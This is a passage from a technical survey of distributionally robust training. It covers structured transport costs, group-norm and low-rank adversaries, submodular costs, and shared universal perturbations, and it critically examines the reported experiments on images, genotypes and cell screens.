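Here S(Δ) is the group norm or the nuclear norm of the displacement matrix, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the penalty depends on structure. The algorithm keeps two copies of the displacements. One copy, Δ, follows the gradients of the loss, and the other, Γ, has the required structure. A third matrix U, the multiplier, accumulates the differences between the two copies, and a number η controls how strongly they pull each other together. (Farnia and colleagues write ρ for η, but ρ is already the radius here.) In outline, a training step runs as follows:

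1. Draw m samples as a group and set Δ, Γ and U to zero.
2. Move Δ a short way along G − λ(1 − α)Δ − η(Δ − Γ + U), where row i of G is the gradient of the loss at x_i + δ_i.
3. Compute Γ from Δ + U. For a universal perturbation, replace every row by the average row. For the group norm, shorten every column by λα/η, and set any column shorter than that to zero. For the nuclear norm, do the same to the singular values.
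4. Add Δ − Γ to U.
5. Move the model parameters θ a short way down the gradient of the loss at the displaced samples.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 before step 5 brings the displacements closer to the worst case but takes extra passes through the network.

The earlier example with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) shows the steps at work. Its group-norm penalty corresponds to λ = 4 and α = 0.5. With η = 2 and a step size of 0.25, the first sample moves like this:

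| Round | Displacement in Δ | Displacement in Γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.04, 0) |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.13) | (0.42, 0) |
| 3 | (0.61, 0.06) | (0.61, 0) |
| 4 | (0.70, 0.03) | (0.70, 0) |
| Limit | (0.79, 0) | (0.79, 0) |

The second sample moves the same way, but with the opposite sign in the second feature. In Γ, the weak feature is exactly zero from the first round, whereas Δ only approaches zero. Γ's error in the strong feature halves every round.

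When the adversary's objective is concave, η affects only how many rounds the search needs. But if the algorithm runs only a few rounds per model update, a badly chosen η keeps the adversary from reaching its worst case, which weakens the training. Changing λ or α changes which distributions the model has to withstand.

A universal perturbation can be handled more simply, without two copies, by keeping a single vector δ and moving it along the mean gradient of the group. The nuclear norm adds a singular value decomposition to every round. For 200 colour images of 3,072 values each, this takes a few hundred million multiplications, which is usually little compared with passing the same images forwards and backwards through a convolutional network. Shrinking columns takes almost no computation.

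### The convergence theorem

Farnia and colleagues prove that GDADMM converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer reduce the worst-case objective to first order. The theorem requires

L ≤ λ(1 − α)

where L is again the smoothness constant of the loss. As with separate ascent, the condition makes the adversary's objective concave. Only the squared part of the penalty counts towards it, because the norm S grows in a straight line as the displacements get longer. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 therefore doubles the λ that the theorem needs, and a penalty consisting only of the norm can never satisfy it unless the loss has no upward curvature at all.

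For networks, this condition is even more restrictive than it was with a per-sample cost. With the earlier illustrative values (a gradient norm of 10 and an L of 10,000), a group of 200 and α = 0.5, λ must be at least 20,000, so the weight λα on the norm is at least 10,000. The whole gradient matrix has a length of 10√200, or about 141, so every column and singular value is far below that weight. The adversary therefore does best by moving no sample, and robust training becomes ordinary training. The adversary can move samples only if α is below about 0.014, and even then the typical displacement is at most 0.001. AlexNet also normally uses ReLU activations, for which L is generally not finite.

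The condition is stricter than necessary for universal perturbations. If all samples move by the same δ, only the average curvature of their losses matters. If the loss along some direction curves upwards by L at half the samples and downwards by L at the other half, the average loss is a straight line, and any positive penalty makes the search concave in that direction. Nobody has measured how much curvature cancels for real networks, although it could be calculated along a few chosen directions. An adversary strong enough to matter for images would need a far smaller penalty than the theorem allows, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

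### Image classification

Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet for 10,000 iterations on groups of 200 images, which is 33 passes through the 60,000 training images of MNIST or 40 through the 50,000 of CIFAR-10. Under universal perturbations, the model trained with the group cost classified 97.6% of MNIST images correctly, compared with 96.8% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 75.2% and 74.5%.

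The gain on MNIST removes a quarter of the errors, but on CIFAR-10 it removes only about 3%. Both data sets have 10,000 test images, so if the accuracies come from all of them, the gaps correspond to 80 and 70 images. If the two models' errors are independent, the choice of test images alone gives the gap a standard error of 0.23 percentage points on MNIST and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST gap is therefore more than three standard errors, and the CIFAR-10 gap is just over one. Comparing the models image by image would give a more precise test, but it would not show how much the result varies between training runs with different random starts. The headline figures have no error bars.

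The small margin is unsurprising. Standard adversarial training already covers every universal perturbation within its cap, so the group cost can help only by avoiding needless caution. A single pattern must also harm ten classes at once, and a pattern that pushes one digit towards a wrong label often pushes another away from one, so the baseline leaves little room for improvement.

The paper presents its results for group-sparse and low-rank perturbations as curves. Such tests favour the new method if the test perturbations have the same structure as the training penalty. This is a reasonable first check that the algorithm works, but a user who does not know the structure of the next shift also needs results for cases where the two structures differ. Ordinary attacks, which choose a separate perturbation for every image, are the extreme case. A group cost penalizes those perturbations heavily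 during training, so by design it offers less protection against them. Someone who expects both kinds of change should test for both.

Another limitation is the network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Image classifiers have since become much more accurate. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in the ordinary way, and it was 93% accurate on unaltered images. A gain of 0.7 points on a weak network is little evidence that a better one would gain anything.

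### Genotypes and cancer data

Besides improving robustness, the group norm helps identify features on which the model relies. It leaves many columns of Δ at zero, and the remaining columns mark the features through which the adversary can do most harm. In a feature-selection experiment on genotype data, Farnia and colleagues obtained 94.5%, against 92.0% for the LASSO, a linear regression method that selects features by setting most weights to zero. This 2.5-point difference is the largest of the paper's headline gains. But the LASSO also uses a different model and penalises weights differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a group cost. The experiment also doesn't involve a change of laboratory.

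The experiment on cancer data is closer to the tumour example because it tests a classifier under low-rank shifts, but those shifts were simulated. A simulated shift has exactly the rank its designer chose and leaves the mix of patients unchanged, and the shift at a new hospital may not meet either condition. Leaving one laboratory's samples out of training and testing on them would have shown whether the low-rank penalty captures enough of a real shift.

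### Successors and near relatives

The paper appeared in June 2021 and has not been revised. As of late 2026, there was apparently no published replication and no later work that trains a network with a group transport cost. Several papers have used parts of the idea, and some test it on real shifts.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) gives every group its own robust loss, but it does not use a group cost, because its ground cost still compares one original point with one new point. Moving samples within a group in opposite directions therefore has the same cost as moving them together.

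*Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (Zhu, Wu and Xie, November 2026) again uses low-rank displacements, but to evaluate a model that is already trained. Each observation is a matrix, such as a rainfall map. The adversary must build every displacement from the same few row and column patterns, but it can combine them in different amounts for each observation. Zhu, Wu and Xie tested the method on a model that forecasts average rainfall six hours ahead in 16 blocks of an 80 × 80 grid. They set the Wasserstein budget so that an unrestricted adversary would double the forecast loss on the fitting data. On the 730 evaluation maps, an adversary limited to four well-chosen patterns of each kind increased the loss as much as an unrestricted one, and the computation took about 0.001 seconds instead of 0.67.

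The restriction does not weaken the adversary there, because the model uses only the 16 block averages and changing anything else has no effect on the loss. The low-rank adversary therefore finds the same worst-case risk as the per-sample one, and much faster. When Zhu and colleagues instead took four patterns of each kind from the main variation in the rainfall data, the increase in risk was 24% smaller. They treat the missing 24% as worst-case risk that the adversary failed to find. But if real shifts follow the main variation in the data, guarding against that extra risk would be needlessly cautious. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how the data shift, which cannot be determined from the loss. Like the nuclear norm, the restriction also allows two observations to move in opposite directions along the same pattern.

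Zhu and colleagues handle curvature differently from the 2021 theorem. They keep the budget fixed and add L/2 times the unused part of the budget to the expected loss. The sum is concave, and its maximum is an upper bound on the worst case because the added term is never negative. The expected loss at the current displacements is a lower bound, so the user can see how far the search might still be from the worst case. The bounds are certain to meet if the typical displacement the budget allows is less than the typical gradient norm divided by 2L, which is 0.0005 for a gradient norm of 10 and an L of 10,000. The method suits models whose curvature is modest and known, such as the linear forecaster with a squared loss, but for large networks it has the same problem as GDADMM.

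### Tests on held-out domains and laboratory batches

The best evidence that sharing displacements can help comes from methods without a transport cost. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on several domains and tested them on another. In one of their data sets, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On NICO, a set of object photographs with varying backgrounds, they first compared separate perturbations with one perturbation per domain. As they enlarged the training perturbations, accuracy collapsed with separate perturbations but held up better with shared ones. This fits the two-point example, where a large enough per-sample ball lets the adversary erase the difference between the classes.

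They then proposed two training methods. In MAT, the adversary optimises k perturbations for each domain and adds their weighted average to every image there. In LDAT, it adds a single perturbation that has low rank as an image, so the low rank concerns rows and columns of pixels and not differences between samples. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the held-out domains, with the paper's error bars:

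| Data set | Ordinary training | Separate perturbations | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.3 | 82.3 ± 0.5 | 82.6 ± 0.5 |
| OfficeHome | 62.1 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.1 | 61.0 ± 0.9 |
| VLCS | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 74.6 ± 0.8 | 75.3 ± 0.3 |
| NICO | 73.2 ± 1.9 | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 | 74.4 ± 1.6 |
| Average | 72.9 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

Shared perturbations did better on average, but the advantage of MAT over ordinary training is one point, and separate perturbations did best on VLCS. The improvement was much larger on a fifth data set, Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 28.1% to 65.4%. However, Colored MNIST is an artificial problem in which colour is a misleading clue to the label, and the researchers chose the training settings for every method based on performance on the test domain. The MAT result also has an error bar of 8.1 points.

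In MAT, every image in a domain receives the same weighted average of k vectors. An average of vectors no longer than ε is itself no longer than ε, so MAT allows exactly the same shifts as a single universal perturbation per domain, whatever the value of k. Wang and colleagues describe k as setting the rank of the perturbations, but its role is less clear than that. The value of k does affect the search. With equal weights, each vector receives 1/k of the gradient and contributes 1/k of the average, so one step moves the combined perturbation only 1/k as far. This may be why accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 23.4% at k = 1,000.

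Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026) study real laboratory batches in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*. Their data are microscope images of human cells in which researchers had suppressed one of about 1,100 genes. The classifier has to identify the suppressed gene in experimental batches that were absent from training. Each minibatch comes from a single culture plate, so it is a real group. The adversary changes the mean and spread of each feature channel in the network's last block, applying the same shift and stretch to the whole minibatch. The size of the change is a random number times a parameter that gradient ascent adjusts to raise the loss. The method does not penalise distance, but adding a penalty on the two changes would bring it close to the affine maps that Reisizadeh and colleagues used for devices.

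The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out batches, averaged over five random starts, for data with all six colour channels and with only three. AdvStyle is an existing method that alters the mean and spread of each image separately. With renormalisation, the network recomputes its internal means and variances from the new batch before classifying it.

| Method | Six channels | Three channels |
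|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3 | 28.7 |
| AdvStyle | 71.3 | 21.2 |
| Shared adversary | 74.6 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary training with renormalisation | 86.0 | 40.4 |
| Shared adversary with renormalisation | 87.0 | 39.3 |

In the three-channel results, the shared adversary beats ordinary training by 10.9 points and the separate adversary by 18.4, but much of the gain has other sources. With the usual cross-entropy loss alone, the shared adversary reached 32.3%. A loss that forces the classes further apart added 4.7 points, and a term that keeps predictions on altered and unaltered features similar added 2.6. Tong and colleagues also use CutMix, a technique that pastes part of one training image into another. Ordinary training with CutMix is therefore the fairer baseline. It reached 38.4% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, 1.2 points below the shared adversary.

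In their repeated runs, the accuracy of ordinary training on the three-channel data had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between random starts. This is larger than either of the gains that Farnia and colleagues reported in 2021 under universal perturbations. The data sets are too different for a direct comparison, but with variation this large, a single run per method is not enough.

Renormalisation helped more than the adversary on the six-channel data, adding 15.7 points to ordinary training. It requires no adversarial search, but it needs a reasonably large batch from the new laboratory because it estimates the shift from the samples. With only eight images at a time, accuracy fell sharply and varied widely between runs. A hospital that sends one sample at a time cannot use renormalisation, so the model has to be robust to a shift it has not been exposed to.

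## Transport costs that discount moving related samples together

A group cost depends on the displacements of all the samples in a group. Another way to make the cost of moving one sample depend on how the others move is to keep the ordinary transport plan but change how the individual costs are combined. The submodular costs of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do this by making the total cost a nonlinear function of the plan.

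### A lower charge for each further match

Suppose first that every sample goes whole to a single destination. Call a sample u together with its destination v a match, and let F(S) be the total cost of a set S of matches. The function F is submodular if, whenever S is part of a larger set T and e is a match outside T,

F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T)

Adding e to the larger set increases the transport cost by no more than adding it to the smaller set does. With the usual transport cost, the two increases are always equal.

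To specify which matches are related, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues divide the original points into regions U_k and the destinations into regions V_l. They add up the ground costs within each pair of regions and apply an increasing concave function g to each sum:

F(S) = Σ_kl g( Σ c(u, v) over the matches in S from U_k to V_l )

With g(x) = √x, moving two samples from the same region into a single destination region, each at a ground cost of 1, has a total cost of √2 ≈ 1.41, because the second move adds only 0.41. The total is 2 if the samples move to different regions. The usual transport cost is 2 in both cases.

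In their experiments, they apply the discount only after the sum passes a threshold α, using g(x) = min(x, α) + √max(x − α, 0). As printed, this function is not concave, because its slope is 1 below α and unbounded just above it. With α = 1, raising the sum from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.32 to the cost, more than the undiscounted 0.1. Akamatsu (2021), in *A new transport distance and its associated Ricci curvature of hypergraphs*, uses log(1 + max(x − α, 0)) as the second term, which keeps the function concave. With α = 1, three matches of cost 1 then add 1, 0.69 and 0.41 in turn.

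### An opponent who sets the prices

A transport plan γ can also divide a sample's mass between destinations. The Lovász extension carries F over to such plans. Sort the masses on the matches from largest to smallest, w_1 ≥ … ≥ w_N, set w_{N+1} = 0, and let S_j contain the first j matches:

f(γ) = Σ_j (w_j − w_{j+1}) F(S_j)

If the two matches into one region carry masses of 1/2 and 1/4, the plan has two layers. In the first, a mass of 1/4 moves along each match, for a combined cost of 1.41/4. In the second, the remaining 1/4 moves along the larger match alone, at a cost of 1/4. The total is 0.60, compared with 0.75 under the usual cost.

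Submodularity makes f convex, and it gives f a second form:

f(γ) = max over κ in B_F of Σ_uv κ_uv γ_uv

Here an opponent picks a cost matrix κ from the base polytope B_F. The entries of κ for any set of matches may sum to at most F of that set, and all the entries together must sum to F of all the matches. In the example, neither entry may exceed 1 and the two must sum to 1.41. The opponent assigns 1 to the larger mass and 0.41 to the smaller, which again gives 0.60. The structured transport cost W_F(P, Q) is the minimum of f over all couplings of P and Q, so it is the value of a game in which one player picks the coupling and the opponent picks κ.

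Paty and Cuturi (2020) prove in *Regularized Optimal Transport is Ground Cost Adversarial* that this holds far more generally. On a bounded space, minimising any convex function of the plan is equivalent to ordinary transport against an opponent who chooses the ground cost and incurs a penalty that depends on that choice. For a submodular cost, the penalty is zero inside B_F and infinite outside it.

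Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give two algorithms for solving the problem. The simpler one sorts the masses in the transport plan to find the worst-case transport costs, adjusts the plan to suit them, and repeats. Its error falls as 1/√t after t steps. The other, saddle-point mirror-prox, updates the plan and the transport costs together and takes a trial step before each real one. Its error falls as 1/t, but each step takes more computation. It was generally faster in their tests, except on very small problems.

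### Matching handwritten digits

They tested the cost on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. Each test used 100 images from a source collection, with labels, and 100 from a target collection, without labels. They transported the source images to the target images and then classified each test image by its nearest transported neighbour. Each digit class in the source formed a region, while every target image was a region of its own. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

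| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No transport | 41.20 | 33.10 |
| Ordinary transport | 37.72 | 33.68 |
| Entropy regularisation | 55.70 | 43.64 |
| Laplacian regularisation | 54.37 | 37.73 |
| Group-lasso regularisation | 57.12 | 49.49 |
| Submodular cost | 62.97 | 58.34 |

The submodular cost beats group-lasso regularisation, an earlier way to keep classes together by adding a penalty to the plan, by 5.9 and 8.9 points. Much of the gain over ordinary transport doesn't require class labels: entropy regularisation, which only spreads the mass more evenly, already adds 18 and 10 points. The table has no error bars, and with only 100 source images, the results could depend heavily on which images were drawn. The experiment also uses images from the new collection, which are not available when training a robust classifier. It is evidence that related samples move together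 when the data source changes, but it does not test robustness.

### An ambiguity set over a list of candidates

To turn the cost into an ambiguity set, take all distributions Q with W_F(P_n, Q) ≤ ρ. Suppose that mass can only move to points on a finite list of candidates z_1, …, z_M, which includes the training samples. The adversary then solves

maximise Σ_ij γ_ij ℓ(z_j) subject to Σ_j γ_ij = 1/n, γ_ij ≥ 0 and f(γ) ≤ ρ

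The objective is linear in γ and the constraint is convex, so a standard solver finds the true worst case. This holds however irregular the network is, because the solver needs only the network's loss at each candidate. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) describes a similar simplification for ordinary Wasserstein balls when the data can take only finitely many values. Each training step would compute the loss at every candidate, solve for γ, and take a gradient step on the model with weight Σ_i γ_ij on candidate j.

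The opponent's prices also lead to a dual formula. For a positive radius, a minimax theorem allows the maximum over plans and the minimum over prices to change places:

worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 and κ in B_F of { λρ + (1/n) Σ_i max over j of [ℓ(z_j) − λκ_ij] }

For any fixed κ, this formula defines an ordinary transport ball. The structured ball is the intersection of these balls, so it contains Q only if Q is within the radius under every cost matrix the opponent may choose.

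These transport costs can violate the triangle inequality. Akamatsu gives an example with three points in which moving directly from the first to the third has a higher transport cost than the two steps through the second combined. A modeller therefore cannot simply add a radius that allows for sampling error to one that allows for a new laboratory and expect the sum to cover both.

A convex cost can also let the adversary avoid the higher cost of moving samples separately. Suppose that two samples, each with mass 1/2, can reach either of two regions at a ground cost of 1. Sending both to the same region costs 0.71, while sending one to each region costs 1. But the adversary can get the same distribution of destinations as in the second case for 0.71 by splitting each sample equally between the regions. This plan is the average of the two plans that send both samples to one region, and if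 two plans are within the adversary's budget under a convex cost, so is their average. If the samples have different labels, the discount still has some effect, because splitting both samples is not the same as sending one class to each region.

### Why the list has to stay short

Gene expression data has too many possible inputs to list. Ten values for each of 1,000 genes would give 10^1000 candidates. Gradient ascent cannot replace the list, because a point gets the discount all at once when it enters a region, and until then the gradient does not indicate where the region is.

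Refining the list also undermines the discount. Under the square root, moving a mass of 1/2 to one point at a ground cost of 1 has a transport cost of 0.5. If the list contains 100 nearly identical points there, the adversary can spread the mass evenly over them, and the cost under the Lovász extension falls to √100/200, or 0.05. A single sample can therefore get the discount without any related sample moving with it. Adding training samples has a similar effect. When n samples of mass 1/n all move into one region at a ground cost of 1, the total cost is 1/√n, so the same movement costs 0.1 with 100 samples and 0.05 with 400. The radius therefore has to change whenever the list or the training set changes.

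Another option is to apply g to the total transported cost in each pair of regions, Σ γ_uv c(u, v). Dividing mass between neighbouring candidates then does not reduce the cost. But this cost is concave in the plan. If two regions are each at a ground cost of 1, sending all the mass to either one gives a total cost of 1, while sending half to each gives 2√0.5, or about 1.41. A ball of radius 1 therefore contains both extremes and excludes the mixture, which is what one wants if a new laboratory reads either high or low throughout. However, the ball and the adversary's problem are no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a plan that is far from the worst.

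### The same destination or the same displacement

A discount for pairs of regions depends on where samples arrive, whereas an additive batch effect gives them the same displacement. The two can conflict, as the earlier example with samples at +1 and −1 shows. Let both samples belong to one source region, and divide the destinations into a low region below −0.5, a middle region, and a high region above 0.5. Each sample moves by 1.1, with squared distance as the ground cost and a square-root discount:

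| Movement | Destination regions | Usual cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | Middle and low | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Both up | High and middle | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Towards each other | Middle and middle | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| Away from each other | High and low | 1.21 | 1.10 |

The movement with the lowest transport cost is now the one that makes every prediction wrong, while the shared shifts get no discount for being shared. This cost suits changes that move a compact cluster, as between the two styles of handwriting. It can also suit a batch effect if the samples in each source region are much closer together than the regions are wide. Low-rank transport has a similar use. *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (Fernandes Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac, 2023) explains that it restricts the plan to a mixture of K parts, and that within each part a point's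 destination does not depend on its origin.

The framework allows any submodular function, so a modeller could group the matches by displacement instead. Each sample could either stay or move by one of a short list of plausible shifts, such as the 12 differences between pairs of the four training laboratories. With 400 samples there are only 5,200 matches, and all matches with the same shift share a discount. In the two-point example, the shared shifts would cost 0.78 and the opposed movement 1.10.

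Even this would only weakly discourage moving samples in opposite directions. Because g is increasing, the transport cost of moving half the samples up and half down is at most twice that of moving them all up by the same distance, and only 1.41 times when g is a square root. The penalty κ on differences from the mean can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The list may also omit the fifth laboratory's shift.

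### Prices on pairs of moves

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Quadratic-form Optimal Transport*, define a transport cost that depends on pairs of moves. The cost of a plan γ is the expected value of c(x, y, x′, y′), where the moves from x to y and from x′ to y′ are drawn independently from γ. The cost is quadratic in γ because the expectation uses γ twice.

Many familiar quantities have this form, including ordinary transport, where the cost depends on each move separately. The cost (|x − x′| − |y − y′|)² gives the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the plan changes the distances between points. A shared shift leaves these distances unchanged and so has zero cost, but so does a reflection. In the single-gene example, reflecting all readings about the threshold of 5 moves type A from 4.5 to 5.5 and type B from 5.5 to 4.5, which makes every prediction wrong at zero cost. *Towards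 Optimal Transport with Global Invariances* (Alvarez-Melis, Jegelka and Jaakkola, 2019) optimises the plan together with a rotation or reflection of the whole data set. This helps to align word vectors from separately trained models, but it would cause the same problem for the tumour classifier.

For batch effects, a better transport cost is ½‖(y − x) − (y′ − x′)‖², half the squared difference between the two samples' displacements. Its expected value is the variance of the displacements, which is zero only when all samples shift by the same vector, regardless of where they land.

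Most transport costs of this kind are hard to compute. Wang and Zhang show that the problem is convex if the cost of a pair of moves is a bounded, continuous, positive definite function of the two moves, but most such functions don't meet these conditions. The finite version is NP-hard in general. It includes the quadratic assignment problem, which they describe as infeasible to solve for more than about 30 items.

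The convex costs also tend to be higher, not lower, when samples move together. The cost exp(−‖δ − δ′‖²) for a pair of displacements δ and δ′ is positive definite, but it is highest when the displacements are equal. A convex cost that Paty and Cuturi discuss, the largest eigenvalue of the average of δδᵀ over all moves, has the same tendency. If 40 samples each move a distance of 1, this cost is 1 when they all move in the same direction and 1/40 when they move at right angles to one another.

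The variance of the displacements is an exception, because it is easy to compute although it is concave in the plan. Every plan between P and Q has the same mean displacement, the difference between their means. The lowest possible variance is therefore the ordinary squared-distance cost minus the squared difference of the means. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance*, use this as a distance that ignores systematic errors such as calibration drift, and apply it to finding similar thunderstorm patterns. It can't define an ambiguity set by itself, since every ball would contain shared shifts of unlimited size. The remedy is to charge for the mean as well. With d for the difference of the means,

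D_κ(P, Q) = ‖d‖² + (1 + κ)(W_c(P, Q) − ‖d‖²)

For κ = 9, the two-point example again has a transport cost of 1.21 for a shared shift and 12.1 for the opposed movement. The cost is also 12.1 if each reading moves up or down according to its own coin toss. Under the group cost C_κ, this noise cost at most 1.21 because a group could share a single toss. Here the two moves are independent draws from one plan, so they cannot share a toss.

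The penalty form of this problem works for continuous inputs. The variance is the smallest average squared distance between the displacements and any one vector b, so the adversary's problem becomes

max over b of (1/n) Σ_i max over δ_i of { ℓ(θ; x_i + δ_i, y_i) − λ‖δ_i‖² − λκ‖δ_i − b‖² }

This is C_κ with the whole training set as one group. Once b is fixed, each sample can again be searched separately, with a penalty for distance from b. These searches are concave if λ(1 + κ) exceeds L/2. With the earlier illustrative values of 10 for the gradient norm and 10,000 for L, λ = 10 and κ = 500 satisfy this condition and still allow b to be as long as 0.5. Guaranteeing concavity with a per-sample cost limited every displacement to 0.001. The search over b may still have several local maxima, but it involves only one vector, which an algorithm can carry over from one minibatch to the next.

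As of late 2026, apparently no one had published a model trained on an ambiguity set with a submodular or quadratic-form transport cost. Kuhn and colleagues define transport ambiguity sets by an expected ground cost, and *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses that definition. The closest work may be *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), which keeps the ordinary cost but allows only transport plans that preserve a given set of causal equations between the features.

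## Making the adversary reuse one perturbation or one map

Group costs and discounts leave every movement possible at some price. The alternative is to keep an ordinary cost, or a plain cap on size, and give the adversary fewer moves. It chooses one function T from a limited set F and has to apply that function to many samples:

max over T in F of (1/n) Σ_i { ℓ(θ; T(x_i), y_i) − λ‖T(x_i) − x_i‖² }

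If F contains every function and no two samples have the same features, the adversary can still move each sample independently, so the restriction has no effect. If F contains only the shifts x + b, all samples move by the same b. The transport cost is computed per sample in both cases, so the effect of the restriction depends on the choice of F.

### One displacement for the whole data set

The first methods used shifts alone. The main obstacle was computing time, because building a new universal perturbation after every network update takes many slow steps. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Universal Adversarial Training* by keeping a single vector δ throughout training. Each step adds the current δ to all images in a minibatch and updates the network on them. It then moves every entry of δ by ε in the direction that raises the average loss, and clips the result to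 the range [−ε, ε]. There is no inner loop, so training takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

Under this update rule, δ depends more on the last few minibatches than on the whole training set. If two minibatches in a row push a pixel of δ the same way, that pixel ends up at its limit whatever its value was before. The perturbation therefore adapts as the network changes.

Cross-entropy is unbounded, so a shared displacement that gives one image a very large loss can have a higher average loss than one that fools the classifier on hundreds of images. Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss of each image when they build their attacks, and the attacks then succeed on more images.

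Their main comparison used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training method | Unaltered images | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Separate perturbations, one step | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Separate perturbations, seven steps | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| One shared perturbation | 93.5 | 91.8 |
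| One shared perturbation, low-cost version | 93.5 | 86.1 |

The faster version updates the network and the shared perturbation δ from the same gradient computation, so it takes barely longer than ordinary training. Training with a separate seven-step perturbation for each sample took about four times as long as the main shared-perturbation method.

Under attack, shared training is 5.7 points more accurate than the seven-step method, which perturbs each image separately. This lead comes entirely from the unaltered images, since the attack lowers accuracy by 1.7 points after shared training and by only 1.2 after separate training. Training on separate perturbations protected the network well against universal ones, but it also guarded against many other perturbations and left accuracy on unaltered images six points lower than shared training did, which is the needless caution that the two-point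 example predicted.

The shared method also has drawbacks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised AlexNet's accuracy under a universal perturbation of size 10 from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 56.4% to 49.5%. It also leaves the network exposed to changes outside F. When an attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each image, the CIFAR-10 network classified only 17.2% of images correctly.

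### Shared displacements for small groups

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) divides each minibatch into random subsets of s images, called heaps. The adversary finds one perturbation per heap by taking a few steps of gradient ascent on the heap's average loss. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. The computing time does not depend on s, and an epoch took 189 seconds with either shared or separate perturbations.

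Heaps give a risk between the universal and the per-sample one. Let R_s be the expected loss when every random heap of s independent samples gets its own worst displacement:

R_s = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/s) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i + δ, y_i) ]

Let R_uni be the highest expected loss that a single displacement of the whole distribution can cause. Then

R_uni ≤ R_{s+1} ≤ R_s ≤ R_1

The first inequality follows from considering the displacement that is worst for the whole distribution. Its average loss on a random heap has expectation R_uni, and the heap's own worst displacement produces an average loss at least as high.

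For the second inequality, the average loss over s + 1 samples equals the mean of the average losses over the s + 1 subsets that omit one sample. The adversary must use the same displacement for all these subsets. Letting it choose a separate displacement for each subset cannot lower the loss, and the expected loss on each subset is then R_s. Repeating this step down to s = 1 gives the last inequality.

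Mummadi and colleagues prove the ordering for heap sizes that double, where each heap is the union of two smaller ones. The argument by omission proves it for every heap size. Both proofs assume that the adversary finds the true maximum, but a few steps of gradient ascent may not reach it.

The error rates given earlier for groups of different sizes in the two-point example follow this ordering. Training on heaps thus minimises an overestimate of the universal risk. The method of Shafahi and colleagues underestimates it instead. Its δ is already fixed when the next minibatch arrives, so if that minibatch is a fresh draw, its expected loss under that δ is at most R_uni.

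A linear approximation indicates how large a heap has to be. Let ḡ be the mean gradient of the loss over all samples, and v the average squared distance of the individual gradients from ḡ. A shared displacement of length ε then raises a heap's average loss by about

ε √(‖ḡ‖² + v/s)

Suppose ‖ḡ‖, the length of the mean gradient, is a tenth of the typical length of a single gradient. An adversary that must use one perturbation for a whole batch then achieves 0.37 of the per-sample adversary's gain with batches of 8, 0.16 with batches of 64, and 0.10 when the batch is the whole data set. So even with 64 images, much of the perturbation is fitted to the particular images in the batch.

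It is not obvious that photographs should have a common direction. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) attributes it to correlations between the classifier's decision boundaries near different images, which a low-dimensional subspace can capture.

### The trade-off as measured in 2018

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by the smallest change per pixel at which a single perturbation makes a network misclassify 75% of images. Their CIFAR-10 network started at 93.3% accuracy and a robustness of 14.9. For each of three heap sizes, they fine-tuned it under 36 combinations of perturbation size and weight on the altered images. Among the runs that ended with 89.5% to 90.5% accuracy on unaltered images, those with separate perturbations reached a robustness of 34 and 38, those with heaps of 8 reached 35 to 37, and the only one with heaps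 of 64 reached 44.

The gap is plausible but not large compared with the measurement noise. With separate perturbations and equal weights, training at sizes 18, 22 and 26 gave robustness values of 56, 93 and 64, though robustness should change smoothly with size. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, heaps of 32 raised robustness from 8.4 to 14.9 while accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 77.4%, and no run with separate perturbations kept accuracy above 75.8%. At 67% accuracy, however, the two methods had similar robustness, 30.1 and 28.9. Sharing seems to help most when only a small loss of accuracy is acceptable.

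An experiment on street scenes shows what the shared method gives up in exchange. The network had to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and the attacker tried to make it output a fixed false scene. Both training methods left it about equally accurate on unaltered images. The table gives the smallest perturbation that Mummadi and colleagues found to succeed:

| Training method | Separate perturbation per image | Universal perturbation |
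|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbations | 11 | 62.5 |
| Heaps of five | 5.9 | 111.7 |

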